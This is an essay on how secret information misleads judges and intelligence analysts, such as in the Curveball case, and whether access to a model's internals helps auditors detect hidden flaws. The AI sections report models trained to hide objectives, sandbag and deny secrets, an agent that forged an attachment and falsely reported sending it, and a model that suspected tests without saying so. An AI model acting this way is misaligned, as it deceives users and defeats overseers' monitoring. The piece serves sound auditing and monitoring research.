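| Inadmissible evidence | Judges who had not seen it | Judges who had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement demand of $175,000 | Average award of $1,396,000 | Average award of $612,000 |
| Settlement demand of $10 million | Average award of $808,000 | Average award of $2,210,000 |
| Private tape in which the plaintiff admits having no case | 55.6% found for the plaintiff | 29.2% found for the plaintiff |
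| Complainant's sexual history | 49.1% convicted | 20.0% convicted |
| Confession made after the suspect asked for a lawyer | 17.7% convicted | 20.7% convicted |

The settlement demands acted as anchors, pulling awards towards them. The averages exaggerate the effect of the lower demand, because a few very large awards raised the comparison group's average. The median award fell only from $600,000 to $500,000. The tape had a clearer effect. Of the 36 judges who heard it, 10 (28%) found for the plaintiff. The rate was 25% among the 12 who admitted it as evidence, so ruling it out made almost no difference.

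The confession did not have a statistically significant effect, so judges can sometimes put evidence aside. Wistrich and colleagues found the same when judges who already knew what a police search had turned up decided whether the police had enough evidence to justify the search.

These judges broke a rule of evidence, but they did not necessarily become less accurate. Courts exclude private conversations with lawyers to protect their privacy, not because they are misleading. A judge who used the tape was probably more likely to reach the right answer about the contract. Someone who keeps using a false intelligence report gets no such gain in accuracy.

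Dietvorst and Simonsohn argue in *Intentionally Biased* (2019) that people can often ignore information but choose not to. They repeated classic experiments in which participants learned an answer and then had to predict what uninformed people would say. About 70% thought using the answer would make their predictions more accurate. In a further study, only participants who had said they would want to use the answer made biased predictions. The traders with the curse of knowledge may likewise have used the true earnings on purpose.

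A mock-jury study by Dietvorst and Simonsohn suggests a remedy. Earlier work had found that many jurors ignored a recorded confession when the judge said the recording was unreliable, but more of them used it when the judge said the police had recorded it without a warrant. In Dietvorst and Simonsohn's study of 571 participants, fewer people voted guilty when the judge explained what would happen if courts allowed searches without warrants. An agency that withdraws a report should therefore say why it no longer believes the source, because merely telling people to disregard the report may have much less effect.

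A secret report can distort how a reader interprets public evidence, and the distortion can remain after the reader discards the report. Suppose a secret report of a plot raises a reader's estimate of the chance of a coup from 20% to 43%. Newspapers then describe the army as unusually calm, and such calm is half as likely if a coup is coming as if none is. The estimate should fall to 27%, but the reader may decide that the plotters are hiding their preparations well, and stay at 43%. If the agency then withdraws the report, the estimate should fall to 11%, because the calm still counts against a coup. A reader who discards the report but still thinks the calm means nothing will return to 20%.

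### Advice from people without a clearance

People with secrets may also stop learning from people without them. In late 1968, when Henry Kissinger was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser, Daniel Ellsberg warned him about the effects of the clearances he would receive. Ellsberg had worked on Vietnam at the Pentagon and the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In his memoir, *Secrets*, he recalls telling Kissinger that he would first feel exhilarated, then foolish for having written about these subjects without the secret information. Within weeks, he would start to think everyone else was foolish. It would take him two or three years to recognise the limits of what he was reading.

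Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger that access to secrets could make him "something like a moron", unable to learn from people with far more experience. Ellsberg argued that an official listening to an outside expert keeps wondering whether the expert would give the same advice after seeing the files. This is so tiring that the official eventually stops listening. The official also has to lie about what the files contain, and so spends the conversation managing what the expert believes.

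Ellsberg's account is personal testimony rather than data. He said he had seen the change in his superiors, his colleagues and himself, but he published the account more than 30 years later, after becoming famous for leaking secret documents about the war. The Nation's *Who Will Tell the People?* praises the memoir but questions his understanding of his relations with other people.

Laboratory studies have found a milder version of this habit in people without secret information. In 2000 the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger asked people to estimate the dates of historical events, then showed them someone else's estimates and let them revise their own. The advice made them more accurate, but they gave it too little weight. In experiments of this kind, people typically move about 30% of the way towards the adviser's figure. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that this happens because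 people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for the adviser's.

How much weight advice deserves depends on how accurate each person is. If their errors are independent and have variances of $\sigma_1^2$ for the judge and $\sigma_2^2$ for the adviser, the best weight on the advice is

$$w=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

When an adviser is as accurate as the person being advised, the advice should get 50% of the weight, so moving 30% of the way toward it is too little. An official with secret files may be more accurate than an outsider. If the outsider's typical error is one and a half times the official's and their errors are independent, the best weight for the outsider's advice is 31%, and using it reduces the official's typical error by about 17%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both have read the same newspapers, the weight should fall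 to 14%. Officials are therefore often right to give outsiders' advice less weight than their own judgment, but they should seldom ignore it completely.

The economist Georg Weizsäcker studied a similar problem in 2010, using data from 13 experiments. In a typical one, players take turns guessing which of two urns the experimenter is using. Each player privately sees a ball drawn from the urn and is told the earlier players' guesses. When several earlier guesses disagree with a player's own ball, the player should often follow them. Weizsäcker found that the average player did so only when the odds that their own ball was misleading exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds should have been enough. When following others would have paid better, most players stuck with their own ball.

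These players gave too much weight to private information because it was their own, even though it had no official status. This could explain some of what Ellsberg described, but the experiments can't show whether having a clearance makes the tendency worse.

### Facts that nobody puts together

Compartmentalization restricts each secret to people with an approved need for it, so it may leave no one with enough information to see that a conclusion is wrong. Suppose three analysts are deciding whether to trust an informant. All three know the same two reasons to trust him, and each knows a different reason for doubt. Each analyst therefore sees two reasons for trust and only one for doubt, even though the group has three reasons for doubt.

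Psychologists call it a hidden profile when the facts favouring the best option are divided among a group's members. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president, one of whom was the best choice on the full set of facts. When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose that candidate. When Stasser and Titus divided the candidate's good points among the members, about 18% did, even though each group still had all the facts between them.

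One reason is that more people can mention a fact they all know. If each member has a probability $p$ of mentioning any fact they know, the probability that a fact known to $n$ members comes up is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each member has a 30% chance ($p$) of mentioning a fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. Members also arrive with opinions based on the facts they have in common, so they may dismiss a new fact when they hear it.

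The result has held up well. In 2012, Li Lu and two coauthors combined 65 studies of hidden profiles and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

The students in these groups were free to tell each other everything they knew, and often still failed. Intelligence officers may be forbidden to share what they know, which should make the problem worse. But they also have months to ask questions and check records, while the students usually had less than an hour.

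### Curveball

The best-documented case involves an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reconstructed the case in its 2005 report on American intelligence failures.

Curveball had gone to Germany, where he told the intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile plants. The Germans would not let American officers question him, but between 2000 and 2001 they passed almost 100 reports to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated them without establishing whether he was reliable. CIA analysts found his account detailed and consistent with what they already believed. The October 2002 US estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes relied on him almost entirely for its claims about mobile plants. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, repeated the claims to the United Nations in February 2003.

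By then, several people had reasons to doubt him.

| Date | Reason for doubt | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | Curveball seemed hung over, and spoke good English although the Germans had said he spoke none | A Defense Department official who met him, and CIA colleagues |
| April 2002 | Some of his behaviour resembled that of people who invent stories | Another foreign intelligence service, which told the CIA |
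| May 2002 | A different source who seemed to support his account was a fabricator | The Defense Intelligence Agency, which issued a warning but did not withdraw the source's report |
| Autumn 2002 | Curveball might be unstable and making things up | A German intelligence officer, who told the head of the CIA's European division |

The commission found that nobody told Powell about these doubts. The head of the European division said he had warned the CIA's leaders before the speech, but they did not remember any warning. The agencies withdrew Curveball's reports in 2004, after CIA officers finally questioned him. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up.

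Secrecy contributed to the failure in two ways. The Germans refused to give Americans access, which prevented them from testing the story themselves. Restrictions on information about sources also made it hard for analysts to tell whether several reports were independent. Jami Miscik, then the CIA's head of analysis, told staff in 2004 that analysts had mistakenly thought several sources confirmed a claim about Iraq when it came from only one.

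But the Curveball case was only partly a hidden profile. By December 2002 the European division had taken its doubts to the analysts who relied on Curveball, and they defended him. The commission concluded that they gave his reports too much weight because the story matched their existing beliefs. The May 2002 warning also went out to other agencies, whose staff failed to connect it with the report they were using. With better sharing, Powell would have known that CIA officers disagreed about the source, but the analysts might not have changed their minds.

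### What compartments protect

Agencies can't fix this simply by telling everyone everything. Suppose each person who knows an informant's identity has a 0.1% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance of exposure that year is about 2% if 20 people know and 63% if 1,000 do. In 1985 the CIA officer Aldrich Ames began selling the names of Soviet informants to Moscow, which executed at least ten of them. Without some protection, few people would agree to inform.

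*Too Many Secrets* argues that intelligence would be much weaker without some secrecy, but that existing systems of oversight are unsuited to controlling it. The intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims wrote, in an email quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, that the insights behind an information advantage no longer provide one "if you give them away". But she wanted agencies to keep secret only what they had to and leave all other work to unclassified organisations.

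An agency can protect an informant without hiding doubts about them. It could tell analysts that an informant has never met an American officer, or that two reports came from the same person, without giving a name. This would have helped with Curveball. A few details can sometimes identify someone, but sharing them is much less risky than opening the whole file.

### Reforms and their results

Some agencies have long tried to label reports with more than their level of secrecy. NATO uses a British system from the Second World War that grades the source's reliability from A to F and the information's credibility from 1 to 6. The two grades are meant to be independent, because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour, but people usually give matching grades such as A1 or B2. Samet (1975) asked US army captains to interpret the grades in two different tasks and found that about a third of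 their answers were ambiguous or inconsistent between the tasks.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence failures over Iraq, the United States adopted common standards for intelligence analysis. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* describes these standards and the official appointed to monitor them. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, and separate information from assumptions. A report that followed these rules would have made it clearer how much depended on Curveball.

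It is harder to tell whether the standards improved judgment. When 15 trained raters used them to mark 64 reports on imaginary intelligence problems, individual raters agreed poorly, though averages of several raters' marks were more reliable. Even perfect agreement would show only that raters could recognise a report that followed the standards, not that such reports were more accurate.

Agencies also tried sharing more and consulting outsiders. Under a 2009 directive, US intelligence officers had a responsibility to make their information available to colleagues who needed it. The National Intelligence Council built a network of several hundred experts without clearances. But wider access made large leaks easier. After a soldier copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a shared government network in 2010, the State Department temporarily cut the network's access to its cables.

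No published evaluation appears to show whether these changes made forecasts more accurate. Riehle writes that agencies have struggled for years to define success in analysis, and Just Security's *Does Pervasive Secrecy Impede Intelligence Collection?* finds no interest inside the agencies in assessing how secrecy affects their work. One test would be cheap and expose no sources. An agency could give cleared analysts a mix of secret and public reports about events whose outcomes are now known, randomly show or hide the classification labels, and ask for the probability of each outcome. If the analysts forecast better without the labels, they have been trusting secrecy too much, but if they forecast worse, the labels give them useful information.

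## Do auditors who can see inside an AI model reach better verdicts?

No one appears to have given secret files to a randomly chosen group of intelligence analysts, but researchers can run a similar experiment on AI models. They train a hidden flaw into a model, so they know the right answer, then give copies to auditors and choose what each auditor can see. So far, reading the model's internals has helped auditors in some of these tests, usually modestly. Better prompting methods have often helped more, and access to the training data can help even more.

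### What an auditor may see

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Send prompts and read the answers |
| Written reasoning | Read the working that many models write before they answer |
| Weights and internal activity | Inspect or alter what happens inside the model, or train it further |
| Training data | Search the text and examples that the developer trained it on |
| Developer's records | Read internal test results and interview staff |

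An auditor with black-box access sees only a model's outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine its internals. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), black-box access includes not only asking ordinary questions but also writing the first few words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. At that time, outside auditors generally had only black-box access to unreleased models. Some have since had more access. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning.

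A study that grants several kinds of access at once can't show which of them mattered.

### How the tools produce a reading

A language model splits text into words and parts of words and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer represents each piece as a list of numbers, often thousands long. The tools below all start from one of these lists, written $h$.

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property. To build a probe for deception, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, told a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed the instruction with a statement, and recorded $h$. Training then found the numbers $w$ and $b$ that best separated the honest recordings from the dishonest ones:

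$$\text{score}=w\cdot h+b$$

To assess a new answer, the researchers averaged the scores for its pieces of text and compared the average with scores from ordinary conversations. A high score means that the model's activity resembles that of a model playing a dishonest character.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need researchers to choose a property in advance. It breaks $h$ into ingredients called features, only a few of which are active at once:

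$$h\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of numbers for each feature, and $f_i$ is how active the feature is. Researchers work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it most, or ask another AI model to describe it. Many features are active on almost any text, so Cywiński and colleagues ranked features by multiplying each one's average activity by the natural logarithm of 1 divided by how often it is active. A feature with an average activity of 5 that is active on half of all text scores 3.5. One with an average of 2 that is active on 1% of text scores 9.2, so the auditor sees it first.

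A natural language autoencoder turns $h$ into a short written description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model for this. The first writes the description, and the second tries to rebuild $h$ from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt version, $\hat h$, more accurate. The usual measure of success compares its error with that of always guessing the average, $\bar h$:

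$$1-\frac{E\|h-\hat h\|^2}{E\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and these autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. The formula doesn't require the description to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of text.

They also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

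Another tool, the activation oracle, answers an auditor's questions about $h$. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, such as questions about hidden instructions.

All these tools can raise false alarms or produce misleading explanations, but an imperfect reading may still give an auditor a useful lead.

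### Internals or training data?

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published a blind audit of a model with a hidden objective. Developers often train a model using a second one, called a reward model, that scores its answers. Marks and his coauthors trained their model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective. The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model.

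The successful teams could find the flaw by reading the model's internals, searching for the invented documents, or both. A follow-up by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, which used AI agents as auditors, suggests that the documents mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The autoencoder may have been partly a complicated way of searching the training data.

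Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then varied the two kinds of access separately, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent to audit a version of the same flawed model. The agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned about reward models' biases as a documented phenomenon. Without access to the training data, agents that had the natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12% of runs, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Agents that could only talk to the model, or that had a sparse autoencoder, almost never succeeded.

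That 12% is the clearest evidence so far that a model's internals can reveal a flaw without help from training data. The natural language autoencoder also improved the agents' results when they could search all the training data. But it did not help agents that could search only the pretraining text, the large body of text a model learns from first. The invented documents were in that text, and the agents usually found them almost immediately.

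Agents that had only the pretraining text also did better than agents that had all the training data. The agents with all the data tended to assume that the flaw came from later training and looked mainly there. The extra data misled them, much as the teams' names misled the basketball fans.

The test favoured the natural language autoencoder in two ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier research had found signs of the flaw there. At a later layer, the tool's output mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read. They also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. They thought the old rule gave it too little, but the change made it easier for the tool to do well. The tool did not significantly increase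 the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested such tools on three auditing tasks, including detecting whether a misleading hint had influenced a model and whether the model had silently made something up. Results on every task improved early in the tool's training, but further training made some of them worse. A tool may therefore become less useful to an auditor as it gets better at reconstructing a model's activity.

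In a real audit, evidence from a model's internals can guide a search of its training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its internal activity suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. Researchers then looked for a cause in the training data and found prompts translated into English alongside untranslated answers.

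A model's internals can also suggest things that its written reasoning leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was taking a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the natural language autoencoder found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote about a test. But in an evaluation of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote about a test more often than the tool found signs of suspicion. Nobody can check these readings against the truth, although roughly as expected, they rose when the researchers made the tests less realistic and fell when they made them more realistic.

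### Better questions often help more

Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. The secret was a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. A smaller AI model then tried to guess the secret. It usually did better with one ordinary exchange and a reading from inside the trained model than with the exchange alone. Readings from the original model, before this training, generally didn't help and sometimes made the guesses worse. The gain therefore came from information inside the trained model, not from having more to read.

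When the auditor asked about the secret directly, black-box techniques worked best. Starting the model's answer for it, or getting it to write the user's side of the conversation, led to success rates above 90% for the instruction and the gender. Internal tools also helped with these two secrets, but less. Hardly anything worked well for the secret word. Plain questions would have done much worse than these techniques, because the researchers had trained the models to resist such questions.

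An earlier draft of the study made internal tools look better. In that version, the training data for two of the models was so narrow that it left unusually clear traces in their activity. Cywiński and colleagues then mixed in unrelated conversations, and the tools became less effective on the secret-word model. Other experiments with planted flaws may exaggerate the value of internal tools for the same reason.

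AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only converse with the model. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. All three were black-box techniques in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without the second model, these techniques did no better than conversation.

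The value of internal tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the audited models. The table shows results averaged across five such tools.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training against confessing | Change in success rate with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| From examples of it | Weaker | About +1 point |
| From documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
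| From examples of it | Stronger | −3.8 points |

These changes average out to almost nothing, partly because one tool lowered the success rate to 22.3%. That tool altered the model's activity to try to make it more honest, and some of the drop came from models admitting to faults they did not have. The other four tools must have raised the success rate by about 3 points on average.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that revealed a behaviour when tested alone often failed to help the agent. Sometimes the agent didn't use them, as in two-thirds of the runs that offered one black-box technique. Information could also distract the agent. When it read summaries of another program's conversations with the model, it questioned the model directly only about a third as often. In other cases it failed to see what the evidence meant. For one model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse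 autoencoder pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code.

Internal tools did make a large difference in some cases. On one of the models biased against regulating AI, the agent discovered the bias in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable one might make better use of all the tools.

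Comparisons like these depend on how well the auditor questions the model. If a tool helps only because the auditor without it asked poor questions, the gain is little evidence that seeing a model's internals helps. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the elicitation confounder, and they designed their experiment to avoid it. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules that depended on one to four of ten facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to describe a false rule confidently. Every auditing agent saw the same ten decisions by a model, and some also saw the output of one internal tool for those decisions. All the agents then predicted the model's other decisions.

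When the explanations were truthful, black-box questioning did at least as well as every internal tool. Tools that traced which facts had most influenced a decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points when the explanations were missing or false. Sparse autoencoders and two other methods did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues think those methods mostly detected which facts were present, whether or not the model's decision depended on them.

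They also proved a limit on what an internal reading can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the auditor has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the internal reading, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision about it. Then the best achievable accuracy, $A$, satisfies

$$0\le A(D,V,W)-A(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

where $I$ measures how much the reading reveals about the decision beyond everything else the auditor has. If the explanation already reveals the rule, $I$ is zero and the reading can't help. The left-hand side is a version of Good's theorem, but the AuditBench agent was not an ideal reasoner, and its results sometimes got worse.

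### An audit that included innocent models

In all the experiments described so far, every model the auditors judged had something to find, so an auditor who suspected every model could do well. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also included models with nothing to find. They ran an auditing game with five models, two of which hid some of their abilities in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. A team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to judge the models using probes and the models' outputs. The team then had another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models.

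| Model | Truth | Team's probability of sandbagging | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |
| Brier score | | 0.63 | 0.45 |

Under the game's rules, the team judged one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its probabilities give Brier scores far worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%. Those probabilities probably overstate how sure the team was, because it could win only by giving each sandbagging model a probability of at least 90%.

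Probes gave the team good evidence about Cedar, indicating deception strongly and consistently. The team did not trust them and concluded that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. If the team had trusted the probes and put the probability that Cedar was deceptive at 75% instead of 25%, its Brier score would have improved only to 0.53, because it would still have accused three innocent models.

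Being allowed to train the models helped more. The team trained Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question, and its performance jumped, which suggested it already had the ability. Taylor and colleagues believe the same method would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew if the team had had time to use it. However, some innocent models also improved after such training, and five models and one team are too few to estimate how often any of these methods works.

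### Auditing the developer

Auditors can use a developer's records to answer questions that they can't answer by examining any single model, such as how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR then studied the question from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on test results, computing power, headcount and AI use.

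METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could plausibly be from about 1.3 to 3 times, as *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also notes. On Anthropic's main index of test results, progress was 1.9 times as fast, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

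METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July. But METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report, which was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the overall speed-up was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

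Anthropic had at least as much information as METR, and its private estimate was close to METR's, so the public report understated the speed-up mainly because of how the company summarised its evidence. Access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately, and check the company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) had found that the corresponding section of an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and unclear questions.

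Readers can't check METR's own reasoning in the same way. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered. It acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another auditor might have read it differently.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), a METR employee who had not seen the redacted evidence, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A few days earlier, the company had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra's conclusion doesn't show that the redacted evidence was unnecessary, because the public version included the conclusions METR had drawn from that evidence.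 Researchers also can't score METR's verdict as they score audits of planted flaws, because nobody knows the true speed-up.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use many models, some flawed and some not, and randomly assign auditors to four groups. All four groups could talk to the models and would have the same amount of time and the same good prompting tools. One group would get nothing else, one would also get access to the models' internals, one would get the training data, and one would get both. Comparing the groups would show how much access to internals helps auditors with and without training data.

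A fifth group should get readings that look real but come from an unrelated model, much as Cywiński and colleagues used readings from the original one. If those auditors became more confident without becoming more accurate, the readings would have the same effect as learning a fortieth fact about a racehorse. Measuring this would require auditors to give a probability that each model is flawed, a step few existing experiments include.

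*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes two further design features worth copying. Its auditing agent has 15 turns, and using an internal tool takes up two of them, so the tool has to be more useful than the questions the agent could have asked instead. The design also measures how much relevant information a tool's output contains separately from how well the agent performs with the tool. If a tool fails to help, these measurements would show whether its output contains too little relevant information or auditors use it badly.

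The experiment would need to be large. If auditors without internals find 35.5% of flaws, as in AuditBench, the number of audits of flawed models needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement is about

$$n=\frac{7.84\,\big[0.355(0.645)+0.405(0.595)\big]}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}500$$

AuditBench ran 896 audits with each tool. Repeated audits of one model, like forecasts on one question, are not independent, so building more models would help more than repeating audits on the same ones. The UK team spent 32 person-hours on each model in its first phase. At that pace, 1,500 audits would take 48,000 person-hours for each group, so AI agents would have to do most of the auditing, with enough human teams to check whether people get the same benefit from the tools.

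Some of the audited models should also have flaws that arose by accident during ordinary training, because planted flaws may be easier to detect from a model's activity. Researchers would then have to establish independently which models were flawed. They could, for example, leave a known error in the training data of some models and confirm its effects before the audits began.

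## How readings of a model's internals can mislead

An overseer who can read a model's internal activity may make the same mistakes as an analyst with a secret file. The overseer, whether a person or another AI model, might forget how rare real faults are, trust a reading because of where it came from, or keep relying on a source that has stopped being accurate. But overseers have two advantages over intelligence agencies, which cannot repeat an event such as a coup to measure how often an informant would report it. Overseers can test a tool on models with known faults, as researchers did in the auditing games, and they can repeat a reading as often as they like.

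### Most alarms are false when faults are rare

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's answers is deceptive, and a probe flags 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. Among 100,000 answers, the probe flags 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged answers, or about 8%, are deceptive.

The flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 90, but the base rate of deception is very low. An overseer who ignores the probe and always puts the chance of deception at 0.1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0010. One who puts it at 8% for flagged answers and almost zero for the rest does slightly better, at 0.0009. One who takes each flag to mean a 90% chance of deception scores 0.0082, about eight times worse than ignoring the probe.

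Auditors without access to a model's internals can also raise false alarms. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models* (2026) tested an AI auditor that could only query medical prediction models, some of which had planted flaws. The auditor found nearly every planted flaw but also reported problems in almost every clean model.

### How often deception probes are wrong

Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUC, which measures how well it ranks deceptive cases above honest ones. A probe can have an excellent AUC and still miss most deception when overseers can tolerate very few false alarms.

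In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported a probe that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers in their tests, at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. They still didn't think it was a robust defence.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on longer tasks in which AI agents used simulated email, shopping and music services. In each task, something went wrong or put pressure on the agent, and the researchers compared the agent's report with what it had done. One agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own file with the same name, sent that, and told the user it had sent the label.

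The probe for false reports had an AUC of 0.979. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 runs with a false report. It caught 21 when the threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and all 37 at 5%. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, so a 1% rate per turn could mean false alarms in from about 1% of honest runs, if the alarms cluster in the same runs, to 16%, if each falls in a different run.

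This probe also read a different model's internals, not the agents' own. Zhang and colleagues replayed the agents' transcripts through that model, so the probe had no information about the agents that a reader of the transcripts lacked.

The best recent results are in *Telling FIBS*, by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), who trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts and tested them on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task. In one set of tests, their best probe had an AUC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best AI monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was much larger when false alarms had to be rare. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe on one large model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a leading text monitor. But the researchers set each threshold using the same data they scored, and an overseer watching a new model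 would have to set it in advance.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so. A probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When the model's instructions described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally but still denied having the goal. The probe flagged only 2% of these denials, no more than its false-alarm rate, so an auditor who tested only this case would have missed the goal. The researchers suggest that the model might not "believe" it has the goal in this role.

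The last column below assumes that 1 case in 1,000 is deceptive.

| Study and target | Caught | False alarms | Chance that a flagged case is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, deceptive answers | 95% to 99% | 1% of ordinary conversations | About 9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, false reports | 19% | 1% of turns | At most 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, false reports | 57% | 2% of turns | At most 3% |
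| Zhang and colleagues, false reports | 100% | 5% of turns | At most 2% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden goal with business customers | 94% | 2% of honest denials | About 4% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, same goal with free customers | 2% | 2% of honest denials | 0.1% |

A probe's error rate on one kind of deception may not apply to another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Matching a probe to each type of deception raised the AUC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for choosing the best single probe, although the researchers chose those matches after seeing the results.

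### Descriptions that sound right

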